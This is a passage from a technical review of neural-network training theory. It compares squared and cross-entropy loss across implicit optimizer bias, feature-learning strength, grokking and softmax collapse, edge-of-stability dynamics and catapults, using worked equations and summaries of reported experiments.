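The matrix cancels from the first equation, which leaves the same condition as for gradient descent with a weight penalty. It stays in the second equation, for AdamW, which describes a minimum of $\mathcal L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^\top D^{-1}\theta$. The penalty term here is the same weighted length that an adaptive method minimises among exact fits under squared loss. AdamW can therefore end at a different point even in a linear model with a unique minimum, which fits the finding that SGD and Adam agree and AdamW differs.

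However, this effect differs from the one Nonnenmacher and colleagues described. Their networks had no weight decay, and the optimizer determined which of many equal-loss solutions training reached. Here weight decay is essential, since Zhao and colleagues saw no collapse without it in runs of practical length. With decay, switching between Adam and AdamW effectively changes the objective.

Their theory concerns a simpler quantity, the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over all classes, which must go to zero for collapse to occur. The cross-entropy residuals of an example add up to zero across classes, so under SGD the loss gradient never changes this sum, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Updates that use only the sign of each gradient entry break this cancellation. For such updates in the model with free features, Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum settles at a positive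 value if the decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, but vanishes if the decay is part of the gradient and the learning rate shrinks to zero.

This sum only shifts all logits together, so the within-class spread and the spacing of the class means are better evidence that the learned features differ. The proof does not apply to squared loss, where an example's residuals need not add up to zero. Han and colleagues also found collapse under squared loss, but the new experiments use only cross-entropy, so they do not show whether AdamW would prevent collapse under squared loss.

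All the runs in the main comparison fit the training data almost perfectly, but under cross-entropy, networks with no training errors can still have losses that differ by orders of magnitude. One pair of runs controls for this, since they reached almost exactly the same training loss. Both used a weight decay of 0.005 and differed only in momentum, 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. Their collapse measures still differed considerably, so equal loss does not imply equal features. However, momentum also speeds up collapse, so longer training might have closed the gap, and the pair does not show that the two runs would end up with different features.

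In a smaller experiment on what a network retains from earlier tasks, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels in a different order. They used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. AdamW rescales each parameter individually, while Shampoo rescales combinations of parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training on each task when the test error was lowest, to reduce the effect of differences in training speed.

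Networks trained with Shampoo represented the images in fewer dimensions and forgot less of the earlier versions. In a related test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, and accuracy on earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference, so Adam's larger steps are unlikely to be the cause. These experiments compare optimizers, not losses. Pascanu and colleagues present them as illustrations of their argument, and the networks are far smaller than those used in practice.

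## Experiments that vary how much the features change

Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved their theorems for networks whose features hardly change during training. They called it "an open question" how features learned from the data contribute to the effects of initialization and optimizer, and gave a partial answer for squared loss. Later experiments varied the amount of feature learning directly, some of them under both squared and cross-entropy loss.

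### Linearizing at a later step

Networks of ordinary width, and networks trained with a large initial learning rate, change their features mostly early in training. Nonnenmacher and colleagues therefore choose a later step $T$, after which the parameters move only a little, and approximate the network around its parameters at that step:

$$f_{\text{lin},T}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_T) + \phi_T(x)(\theta - \theta_T),$$

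where $\phi_T(x)$ is the gradient of the output at step $T$. From then on the earlier algebra applies with the new features. Gradient descent under squared loss ends at

$$f_\infty(x) = f_T(x) + k_T(x)K_T^{-1}(y - f_T),$$

where $f_T$ without an argument holds the training outputs at step $T$, and $k_T$ and $K_T$ are kernels built from $\phi_T$.

Two runs with different parameters at step $T$ generally end at different functions, even if they use the same optimizer from then on. Two runs with the same parameters at step $T$ also end at different functions if one continues with gradient descent and the other with AdaGrad. These statements are weaker than the original theorems, which hold with high probability over the random starting weights, because they apply only to runs for which a suitable $T$ exists and $K_T$ is invertible.

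The two-layer diagonal network of Moroshko and colleagues shows how much this leaves out. With the training example $(2,1)$, target 1 and an initial scale of 0.1, the trained network outputs 0.467 at the test input $(1,0)$. Linearizing at the start predicts 0.400, the lazy solution. Linearizing when the training output has reached 0.5 predicts 0.464, but the network already outputs 0.227 at the test input at that step. The rest of the prediction depends on how the features have changed. By then the first weight responds 4.6 times as strongly as the second to the same gradient, although the two responded equally at the start. From an initial scale of 10, the responses would have stayed nearly equal throughout. The formula takes the features as given, so it doesn't cover the early phase, where the initial scale has its effect. A later $T$ makes the prediction more accurate but leaves less of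 training to predict.

Under cross-entropy, a suitable $T$ may not exist. It is guaranteed to exist only if the parameters converge, and they grow without limit when the labels are 0 or 1 and the network can fit the data. In the same diagonal network under the exponential loss, the balance between the two weights keeps shifting however long training lasts, so the features never settle. One can still linearize shortly before the end of a run, but the result then depends on when training stopped.

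### A map of learning rate against feature learning

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, control feature learning with one number, $\gamma$, which divides the network's output:

$$\tilde f(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0)\right].$$

Training shifts from lazy to feature learning as $\gamma$ increases. The number $1/\gamma$ corresponds to the inverse temperature $b$ in the experiments of Agarwala and colleagues. Subtracting the starting output removes the random function the network computes at initialization, so $\gamma$ affects the result only by changing how the network trains.

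They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and vision transformers on image classification with SGD, under both losses. They varied $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. For each value, they started with a very high learning rate, lowered it until training converged, then tried a range of lower rates. To avoid repeating images, they used enlarged versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a million or more images, and a smaller version of ImageNet with random rotations and crops. Because every step used fresh data, the results are evidence about the path of training and what the network has learned after a given number of steps. They are only indirect evidence about which of the many zero-error solutions training reaches on a fixed training set.

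The map has the same shape for all these architectures, with a few exceptions. $T$ is the number of training steps, $L$ is the number of weight layers, and all entries omit constant factors.

| Limit on the learning rate | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Small $\gamma$: loss barely moves below | $\gamma^2/T$ | $\gamma^2/T$ |
| Small $\gamma$: minimum is unstable above | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma^2$ |
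| Small $\gamma$: training diverges above | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma$ |
| Large $\gamma$: loss barely moves below | $\gamma/T$ | $\gamma/T$ |
| Large $\gamma$: training diverges above | $\gamma^{2/L}$ | $\gamma^{2/L}$ |

### One weight reproduces the map

Atanasov and colleagues derive these limits using a linear network with one unit per layer and a single training example. All $L$ weights start at 1 and receive the same gradient, so they stay equal to each other. If $w$ is their shared value, the scaled output is $\tilde f = (w^L - 1)/\gamma$.

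Under squared loss with target 1, the minimum lies at $w_* = (1+\gamma)^{1/L}$, and the second derivative there is

$$\frac{L^2}{\gamma^2}\,w_*^{2L-2} \approx \begin{cases} L^2\gamma^{-2} & \text{for small } \gamma,\\ L^2\gamma^{-2/L} & \text{for large } \gamma.\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by this number. For a three-layer network, that limit is about $2.2\times10^{-5}$ when $\gamma = 0.01$ and about 22 when $\gamma = 1000$.

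The learning rate $\eta$ has lower limits because training has to finish within $T$ steps. For small $\gamma$, the error decays as $e^{-L^2\eta T/\gamma^2}$, so $\eta$ has to be at least of order $\gamma^2/T$. For large $\gamma$, the weight has to grow well beyond 1 and its initial gradient is only of size $L/\gamma$, so $\eta$ has to be at least of order $\gamma/T$. With two layers, the upper and lower limits both grow in proportion to $\gamma$ (up to a logarithm), and some learning rate works however large $\gamma$ is. With more layers, the upper limit grows more slowly than the lower one, so no learning rate works once $\gamma$ is large enough. Atanasov and colleagues saw this in fully connected networks trained on digits for 1,000 steps, where only the two-layer network trained successfully at every large $\gamma$ they tried.

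The cross-entropy experiments use two classes and give the positive class a target probability of 0.73, which puts the minimum at $\tilde f = 1$, as under squared loss. With 0-or-1 labels there would be no finite minimum. The second derivative at the minimum is about a fifth of the squared-loss value and depends on $\gamma$ in the same way.

The two losses behave differently when the learning rate is too high for the minimum to be stable. With three layers, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the minimum is unstable under both losses. Under squared loss, $w$ goes from 1 to 1.3, then to $-59$, then to about $2\times10^{10}$, because the residual grows with every overshoot. Under cross-entropy, the residual can never exceed 0.73 in size, and $w$ goes from 1 to 1.07, 0.98 and 1.19, then keeps cycling between about 0.99 and 1.19 without converging or diverging. Divergence under cross-entropy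 requires single steps about as large as the weight itself, which means a learning rate of order $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.01$, training with cross-entropy therefore avoids divergence over a roughly hundredfold range of learning rates where training with squared loss does not.

Larger models do converge in this range, though their loss may rise first. Atanasov and colleagues show this with a two-layer linear network trained on one example, which reduces to two trainable numbers. Its loss can rise sharply, then fall as the weights reach a flatter region, an effect known as a catapult. Under squared loss, once the output is far off target, each step changes the tangent kernel $K$ by an amount proportional to $\eta K - 4$. If $\eta K$ lies between 2 and 4, a range only a factor of two wide, the output overshoots, the kernel shrinks, and training eventually becomes stable. They have no such formula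 for cross-entropy, but in their simulations catapults fill the whole range from $\gamma^2$ to $\gamma$. They ran these simulations for about 30,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for squared loss, and some had still not converged. Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with cross-entropy also catapulted at learning rates proportional to $\gamma$.

A network with a small $\gamma$ is therefore reliably lazy under squared loss, because any learning rate much above the lazy range makes it diverge. Under cross-entropy a small $\gamma$ does not guarantee laziness, because in the upper part of the band the weights move out of the region where the linear approximation holds. Practitioners may well train there, because Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate for softmax networks was proportional to $1/b$. Here $1/b$ is $\gamma$, the top edge of the band.

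### Where the scalings agree

Apart from that band, the limits for the two losses depend on $\gamma$ in the same way. Adding learning-rate warm-up and gradual decay did not change these limits. Smaller batches lowered the highest usable learning rate at large $\gamma$ but had almost no effect at small $\gamma$.

Some architectures departed from the pattern. In very deep convolutional networks with residual connections, the learning rate at large $\gamma$ was proportional to $\gamma$. Multiplying each residual branch by $1/\sqrt L$ made the scaling nearly the same at every depth. Vision transformers without layer normalization, which rescales the activations of each input, had a sharp maximum learning rate under cross-entropy.

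Replacing SGD with Adam changes the learning-rate exponents in the same way for both losses. Atanasov and colleagues analyse sign descent, which behaves like Adam without momentum, and find that the useful learning rate scales as $\gamma$ in the lazy regime and as $\gamma^{1/L}$ at large $\gamma$. They confirm this pattern with Adam on a convolutional network under each loss. The losses agree in the one-weight model because they differ there mainly in the size of the residual, which doesn't affect a sign step. When the learning rate is too high, sign descent oscillates forever under either loss.

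At large $\gamma$, SGD training begins with a long plateau in the loss while the kernel of the last hidden layer aligns with the labels. The loss then drops, sometimes in several stages. The early loss curves for different large $\gamma$ coincide when plotted against $\eta t/\gamma$. The exact theory of two-layer linear networks predicts these plateaus under both squared loss and cross-entropy. In the one-weight model, sign descent leaves the plateau almost immediately, so two optimizers can be at quite different stages of feature learning after the same number of steps.

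Atanasov and colleagues also compared the functions that different networks had learned. For each held-out image, they plotted one network's output for the correct class against another's. The outputs of lazy networks with different $\gamma$ agreed almost perfectly, as did those of networks with different large $\gamma$ at the end of training. The outputs of a lazy network and a feature-learning one did not agree. This comes closest to answering the question that Nonnenmacher and colleagues left open. The amount of feature learning affects the learned function even when nothing remains of the starting function, but beyond some point, more feature learning changes the learned function little. However, the comparison pairs networks with different $\gamma$, so it cannot show whether squared loss and cross-entropy lead to the same function at the same $\gamma$.

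Larger $\gamma$ gave equal or better test accuracy if training lasted long enough to leave the plateau. Earlier studies that reused a fixed training set found the opposite at large $\gamma$, so the benefit may depend on fresh data.

### The geometry of the learned features

Accuracy and kernel movement reveal little about which features a network has learned. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the manifold capacity of the clouds of points that the classes form in the last hidden layer. Manifold capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of random dimensions in which a linear classifier can still separate the clouds. It is high when the clouds are compact and well separated.

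They moved networks from lazy to feature learning by changing the output scale or the learning rate, and capacity rose as feature learning increased. In two-layer networks, moderate feature learning shrank the radius and dimension of each cloud. Stronger feature learning reduced the dimension further but let the radius grow again. They also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to its features for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved with moderate feature learning and fell steeply when feature learning was strongest, but there was no such fall on CIFAR-10.

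These results mostly describe squared loss. Chou and colleagues set up their two-layer networks for either loss but used squared loss by default, and they trained all the deep image classifiers with it. Their proof that capacity increases with the learning rate should carry over to cross-entropy. It covers a two-layer network after a single gradient step under squared loss. The output in that proof is so small that the residual is practically the label. The logistic residual at zero output is half as large, so the same argument should work with twice the learning rate. It doesn't cover later steps, where the two residuals differ by more than a constant factor.

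### Grokking and the scale of the output

Some networks fit their training data perfectly and only much later begin to classify new examples correctly. Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022, after seeing it in small arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers modulo a prime. One explanation is that the network first fits the data lazily, with nearly fixed features, and then slowly learns features that generalize. If so, the output scale at the start of training should control the delay.

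In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks with both losses and no weight decay, multiplying the logits by a factor $\alpha$. In shallow networks with squared loss, $\alpha$ controlled when test accuracy rose, as several earlier papers had found. With cross-entropy, $\alpha$ changed how soon the network fitted the training data, but no value of $\alpha$ made test accuracy rise. Deeper networks did not generalize either, so the loss is not the only factor.

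For the failure under cross-entropy they propose a cause that no theory with exact arithmetic contains. Software computes the softmax by adding up exponentials. If the correct logit is far above the rest, the denominator is 1 plus a tiny number. In single precision, adding anything below about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient for the correct class become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the lead of the correct logit at which it happens:

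| Number format | Lead at which the correct-class gradient vanishes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 16.6 |
| Double precision (64-bit) | 36.7 |

The gradients for the wrong classes remain positive, so the gradients no longer add up to zero. The weights can still move, but in a distorted direction. A training loss of $10^{-5}$ is above the single-precision limit, but the maximum-margin theory often becomes accurate only at losses far below that limit.

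Prieto and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With 40% of all possible pairs as training data, collapse came before any progress on the test set. With larger shares, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in, which happened sooner in single than in double precision. When they removed the correct-class gradients at epoch 6,000 from a network that was generalizing normally, learning stopped in much the same way. Gradient descent with a normalized step also stalled, so Adam is not the cause.

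The logits become that large because cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, keeps falling as the weights grow once every training example is classified correctly. Prieto and colleagues found that updates to the output layer lined up closely with the direction that only scales the weights up, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. When they removed the part of the gradient that lies along the weights, networks generalized without the usual delay. They also trained a network on 200 handwritten digits with starting weights scaled up by 100. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, nearly all the examples were in collapse almost from the start. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the collapse eased, and test accuracy improved.

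Their main remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly. Networks trained with it grokked without weight decay. However, StableMax also gives the loss a polynomial tail, and according to Soudry and colleagues such losses do not lead to the maximum-margin solution. The networks may therefore have generalized because the loss changed rather than because the rounding errors were gone. StableMax also did worse than softmax on larger tasks, with 65.9% against 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 51.9% against 60.5% top-five accuracy for a small language model.

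Barron and colleagues run the cleaner test by keeping cross-entropy and computing it accurately. They never add the small sum to 1 before taking the logarithm, so the correct-class gradient does not round to zero. On a task that adds two squares modulo 97, without weight decay, ordinary cross-entropy reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when the lead hit the single-precision limit. The corrected version kept improving to 85%. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay, the ordinary version averaged 94% and the corrected one 100%. Rounding thus causes much of the trouble without weight decay and little of it with weight decay.

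The drop from 61% to 23% involves the optimizer as well as the loss. While every example is beyond the limit, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. When an example slips back below the limit, its gradient returns, and Adam takes a huge step because the average is now tiny. Someone comparing Adam with SGD at very low cross-entropy could mistake this effect for the optimizer's implicit bias toward certain solutions.

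Even with accurate arithmetic, the optimizer affects where cross-entropy training ends. Once the gradients are far below the constant $\epsilon$ in AdamW's denominator, the updates shrink with the gradients until weight decay balances them. The gradient falls exponentially with the correct logit's lead over the other logits, so the lead settles at about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Barron and colleagues measured leads of 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, close to the predicted 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. Test accuracy was at least 99% in all three cases, so $\epsilon$ changed the size of the logits far more than the predictions. Barron and colleagues add that leads this large are uncommon in large-scale training.

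## Step size and curvature under both losses

In a linearized network trained with squared loss, the step size $\eta$ does not affect the endpoint as long as it stays below $2N/\lambda_{\max}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel. In a network that learns features, the kernel grows, so this limit falls during training. At ordinary step sizes, training usually reaches the limit under both losses but then behaves differently under each.

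### The threshold of $2/\eta$

Suppose the loss depends on one parameter $x$ and equals $\frac12 a x^2$. The gradient is $ax$, so one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ takes $x$ to $(1-\eta a)x$. If $\eta a$ is between 0 and 2, the distance to the minimum shrinks. If $\eta a$ is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With $a = 20$ and $\eta = 0.09$, each step multiplies $x$ by $-0.8$, and after 20 steps about 1% of the distance remains. With $\eta = 0.11$, the factor is $-1.2$, and after 20 steps the distance has grown 38-fold.

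On a quadratic loss with many parameters, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so it diverges if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, exceeds $2/\eta$. Standard momentum with coefficient $\beta$ raises this threshold to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, which is $3.8/\eta$ for $\beta = 0.9$.

Classical theory uses a quadratic approximation of a neural network's loss around the current parameters, so it recommends a step size $\eta$ that keeps $2/\eta$ above the sharpness throughout training.

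### Sharpness rises to the threshold

Networks generally don't obey this rule, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-data gradient descent and a range of step sizes under each loss. The sharpness kept rising while it was below $2/\eta$, which they called progressive sharpening. Once the sharpness crossed $2/\eta$, the parameters began to oscillate along the leading eigenvector, as in the quadratic example. In a run with $\eta = 0.01$, the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing.

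Training then recovered. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. The sharpness stayed just above $2/\eta$, and was slightly further above it under cross-entropy than under squared loss. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it under both losses in eleven networks that differed in architecture and activation function.

The step size sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen and colleagues cut it from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. They also replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation at several points in training. Before the edge of stability, training on the approximation gave nearly the same loss curve as training on the real loss. At the edge, training on the approximation quickly diverged for both squared loss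 and cross-entropy, while training on the real loss kept making progress.

Avoiding the edge would take many more training steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228. A step size that stayed below the threshold throughout would need at least 16,622 steps, but with $\eta = 0.16$ the network finished training in 329.

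Sharpness rises more in narrow and deep networks and on larger data sets. It barely rises in very wide networks, whose kernel is nearly constant. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness would settle above its starting value and the learning rate is small enough to let it rise. In mini-batch training, large batches behave like full-data training, while small ones keep the sharpness lower, but not at a fixed level.

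### Why sharpness falls late in cross-entropy training

Near the end of training with cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls well below $2/\eta$. To see why, take a network with one output $f$ and write $g$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to the parameters. The Hessian of the loss $\ell$ on one example is

$$\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell = \underbrace{\ell''(f)\, g g^\top}_{\text{curvature term}} + \underbrace{\ell'(f)\,\nabla^2_\theta f}_{\text{residual term}} .$$

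Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature term accounts for nearly all of the sharpness. Under squared loss, $\ell'' = 1$, so the sharpness is approximately $\lambda_{\max}/N$ and rises as long as the kernel grows. Under logistic loss, $\ell'' = p(1-p)$ for predicted probability $p$, so $\ell''$ shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident.

The effect appears, for example, in a two-layer linear network with balanced layers, where the kernel grows in proportion to the logit. For one positive example with logit $z$, the kernel is $2z$.

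| Logit | Kernel, which equals the curvature term under squared loss | $p(1-p)$ | Curvature term under logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

Under logistic loss the curvature term peaks at a logit of about 1.5 and then falls, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially while the kernel grows only linearly. The Hessian averages over all training examples, so the sharpness falls only after the network has become confident about most of them.

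Cohen and colleagues tested this explanation on a network trained with logistic loss to distinguish airplanes from automobiles. At the end of training, the logits of ten sample images kept moving away from the boundary, and $p(1-p)$ fell for all ten. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix without the factors $p(1-p)$ kept rising until the end, while the sharpness fell. The same happened when they used all ten classes and softmax. A falling sharpness late in cross-entropy training therefore does not mean that the features have stopped changing.

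This explanation fails in one of their runs, which used cross-entropy and a batch size of 8. The sharpness fell during most of training, starting when training accuracy was only 66%.

### Catapults and the first steps of training

If the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ before training begins, the network can catapult into a flatter region, as in the two-layer linear network of Atanasov and colleagues. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this effect in 2020 for wide networks trained with squared loss. A numerical example shows how the output and the kernel interact. Let the output be $f = uv$, the target 0 and the loss $\frac12 f^2$, so that the kernel is $K = u^2 + v^2$. One step of gradient descent gives

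$$f' = f\,(1 - \eta K + \eta^2 f^2), \qquad K' = K + \eta f^2(\eta K - 4).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the threshold is $K = 20$. Starting from $K = 30$ and $f = 0.1$, the output roughly doubles and changes sign at each step, and the kernel barely changes because $f^2$ is still small. By the seventh step the output is $-8.9$, and the loss has risen from 0.005 to about 40. The large $f^2$ then reduces the kernel from 25 to 2.6 in two steps, and training converges with $K$ at about 2.2, far below the threshold.

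Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, mapped such behaviour in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with SGD. They wrote the step size as $c$ divided by the initial sharpness, so the classical threshold is $c = 2$. They found four phases in the first steps of training.

| Range of $c$ | Loss in the first steps | Sharpness in the first steps |
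|---|---|---|
| Below $c_{\text{loss}}$ | Falls | Falls |
| $c_{\text{loss}}$ to $c_{\text{sharp}}$ | Rises, then falls | Falls |
| $c_{\text{sharp}}$ to $c_{\max}$ | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Above $c_{\max}$ | Diverges | Training fails |

Under squared loss, a convolutional network with 5 layers and 512 channels had boundaries at about 2.8, 5.7 and 17, while one with 10 layers and 128 channels had them at about 37, 39 and 49. The threshold of 2 is therefore a good guide to the first steps of wide, shallow networks but not of deep, narrow ones, where sharpness drops so quickly that the loss need not rise at all.

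Under cross-entropy the phases come in the same order, but the measurements are noisier. Even in wide networks, the loss begins to catapult only at $c$ of about 4 or more. A likely reason is that the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the logits move away from zero, so the quadratic approximation overstates the danger of a large step. As networks get narrower, the largest usable $c$ consistently falls under cross-entropy but can rise or fall under squared loss.

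### How training stays at the edge under squared loss

A catapult happens once, whereas at the edge of stability the oscillation continues for a long time without growing out of control. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) attributed this to the third-order term in the expansion of the loss. Let $S$ be the sharpness, $q$ the leading eigenvector and $x$ the distance by which the parameters have strayed along $q$. The gradient there is approximately

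$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta + xq) \approx \nabla\mathcal L(\theta) + S\,x\,q + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S .$$

The term $Sxq$ changes sign as the parameters jump from one side to the other, so it largely cancels over two steps. The $x^2$ term never changes sign, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. Once the oscillation is large enough, it pushes the sharpness below $2/\eta$. The oscillation then shrinks, progressive sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats.

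This expansion holds for any smooth loss, but $\nabla S$ has different sources under the two losses. Under squared loss, a linear model has a constant Hessian, so $\nabla S = 0$ and gradient descent above the threshold diverges. Training with squared loss can recover only if the features change. Under cross-entropy, the curvature also depends on the logits, so even a linear classifier can recover.

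### Large steps on separable data

For logistic loss, the curvature is never larger than the loss, because

$$p(1-p) \;\le\; 1-p \;\le\; -\log p .$$

In a linear classifier whose inputs have length at most 1, the sharpness is at most the average training loss. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is therefore stable once the loss falls below $2/\eta$, which is 0.02 for a step size of 100.

It is less obvious that the loss gets that low, since large early steps can raise it. Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu (2024) studied this for logistic regression on separable data with full-data gradient descent. According to *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), they found that the loss oscillates for only a limited number of steps before training enters a stable phase in which the loss falls predictably.

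Emmanouilidis and colleagues extend the analysis to mini-batches and more than two classes. For a linear classifier with $K$ classes that starts from zero weights, they prove that the lowest expected loss over the first $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{K - 1 + \ln^2(\gamma^2\eta t) + \eta^2\left(1 + \frac1b\right)^2}{\gamma^2\,\eta\, t},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\gamma$ is the margin by which some classifier of norm 1 separates the data. The bound holds for any step size, but larger steps do not always improve it. With 10 classes, $\gamma = 0.1$, large batches and a million steps, the bound is about 0.0095 for $\eta = 1$, 0.0024 for $\eta = 10$ and 0.010 for $\eta = 100$.

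Mini-batch noise can push the weights out of the stable region. Emmanouilidis and colleagues show that, with high probability, the weights return within a limited number of steps. Exits become rarer as the loss falls, because gradient noise and curvature both shrink with it. If the current loss is $L$, the probability of leaving at the next step is at most of order $\exp(-b/(\eta L^{3/2}))$. They prove similar results for two-layer networks with fixed output weights and activation functions whose slope stays well above zero.

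With cross-entropy loss on separable data, the edge of stability is temporary because the loss and the sharpness both go to zero. The step size therefore cannot be inferred from the final sharpness.

### Cycles when the minimum is finite

Cross-entropy has a finite minimum when labels conflict. For an input with a positive label nine times out of ten, the best logit is about 2.2. The curvature there is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so if the model trains its logit $z$ directly, the minimum becomes unstable once $\eta$ exceeds 22.2. The update is

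$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,(\sigma(z_t) - 0.9).$$

With $\eta = 24$, the logit ends up alternating between 1.75 and 2.90. With $\eta = 29$, that cycle is unstable too, and the logit cycles through 1.43, 4.12, 1.69 and 3.32. Repeated period doubling is a standard route to chaos, but the logit never goes to infinity because its residual is bounded.

*Product-Stability* explains when such cycles appear. For a loss $l(z)$ with a minimum at $z_*$, it computes

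$$\alpha = 3\,l'''(z_*)^2 - l''''(z_*)\,l''(z_*).$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, gradient descent started near the minimum settles into a two-step cycle around it for step sizes slightly above the threshold. *Product-Stability* proves that $\alpha$ is positive for binary cross-entropy with any target probability. Squared loss has $\alpha = 0$, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

With a second layer, the cycle turns into convergence. Let the logit be the product $uv$, so that the kernel is $s = u^2 + v^2$. When $\eta$ is small and $s$ is large, the logit moves as if gradient descent were training it directly with a step size of $\eta s$. The logit therefore alternates between two values on either side of the minimum, where the residuals $r_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ have opposite signs. Two steps multiply the kernel by about

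$$1 + 2\eta^2\, r_t\, r_{t+1},$$

which is slightly less than 1. The kernel shrinks, the two values move together, and the model comes to rest just below the threshold, with a sharpness of

$$\frac2\eta - \frac{3\,l''(z_*)^4}{\alpha}\,\eta$$

up to smaller terms. For a target probability of 0.9 this is about $2/\eta - 0.017\eta$, or 19.998 at a step size of 0.1. Cross-entropy with a finite minimum can therefore keep the lasting link between step size and final sharpness. The same two-layer model under squared loss is, if anything, a worse match for real networks, because its final sharpness is significantly below $2/\eta$. Squared loss gives an endpoint just below $2/\eta$ only when the model has more layers.

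The proof assumes that training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is already slightly above the threshold, so it doesn't explain why sharpness rises.

### Step size and the solution that training reaches

Under squared loss, the step size at the edge of stability influences which solution gradient descent reaches, an effect that linear theory rules out. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* studies a model with output $w_1^2x_1 + w_2^2x_2$. If this model is trained on the single example $x = (0.5, 3)$ with target 1, using tiny steps from small weights, it relies almost entirely on $w_2$. This solution has the smallest weights but a sharpness of about 12. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.25$ cannot settle there, because the stability threshold $2/\eta$ is 8. It can settle only where at least 40% of the output comes from $w_1$, so its prediction at the test input $(1, 0)$ is at least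 0.8 instead of almost 0.

With a positive label and logistic loss, the same model has a sharpness of at most about 2.7 at any solution that classifies the example correctly. A step size of 0.25 therefore rules out none of these solutions. Only step sizes above about 0.74 could affect the path, and even then the constraint disappears as the logit grows.

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), who introduce the model in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, also tested the effect in real networks under both losses. They trained their main network, which has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 with full-data gradient descent. All runs in a comparison started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss. They first followed gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and recorded the maximum sharpness along its path, $s_{\text{GF}}$.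 Under squared loss, runs with a step size $\eta$ below $2/s_{\text{GF}}$ ended with nearly the same sharpness and parameter norm. Above that threshold, the final sharpness fell in proportion to $1/\eta$, and the norm generally grew.

Under cross-entropy the change occurred at about the same step size, $2/s_{\text{GF}}$, but the final sharpness was below $s_{\text{GF}}$ for small steps and below $2/\eta$ for large ones. On MNIST the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, oscillated there and then dropped. The drop was larger than in the runs of Cohen and colleagues, probably because Matveev and colleagues trained to a lower loss. At an average cross-entropy of 0.01, the correct class typically has a probability of 0.99, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, or 4% of its maximum. Larger steps still led to flatter endpoints, so the link between step size and sharpness was weaker but still present.

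Matveev and colleagues also found that cross-entropy training often failed at step sizes below half the initial threshold, while squared-loss training often converged at higher ones. Kalra and Barkeshli, by contrast, found that cross-entropy tolerates larger steps before the loss catapults. These findings may be compatible, because a run can avoid divergence without reaching a low loss, as in the cycles above, and the two groups used different initializations and measured different things.

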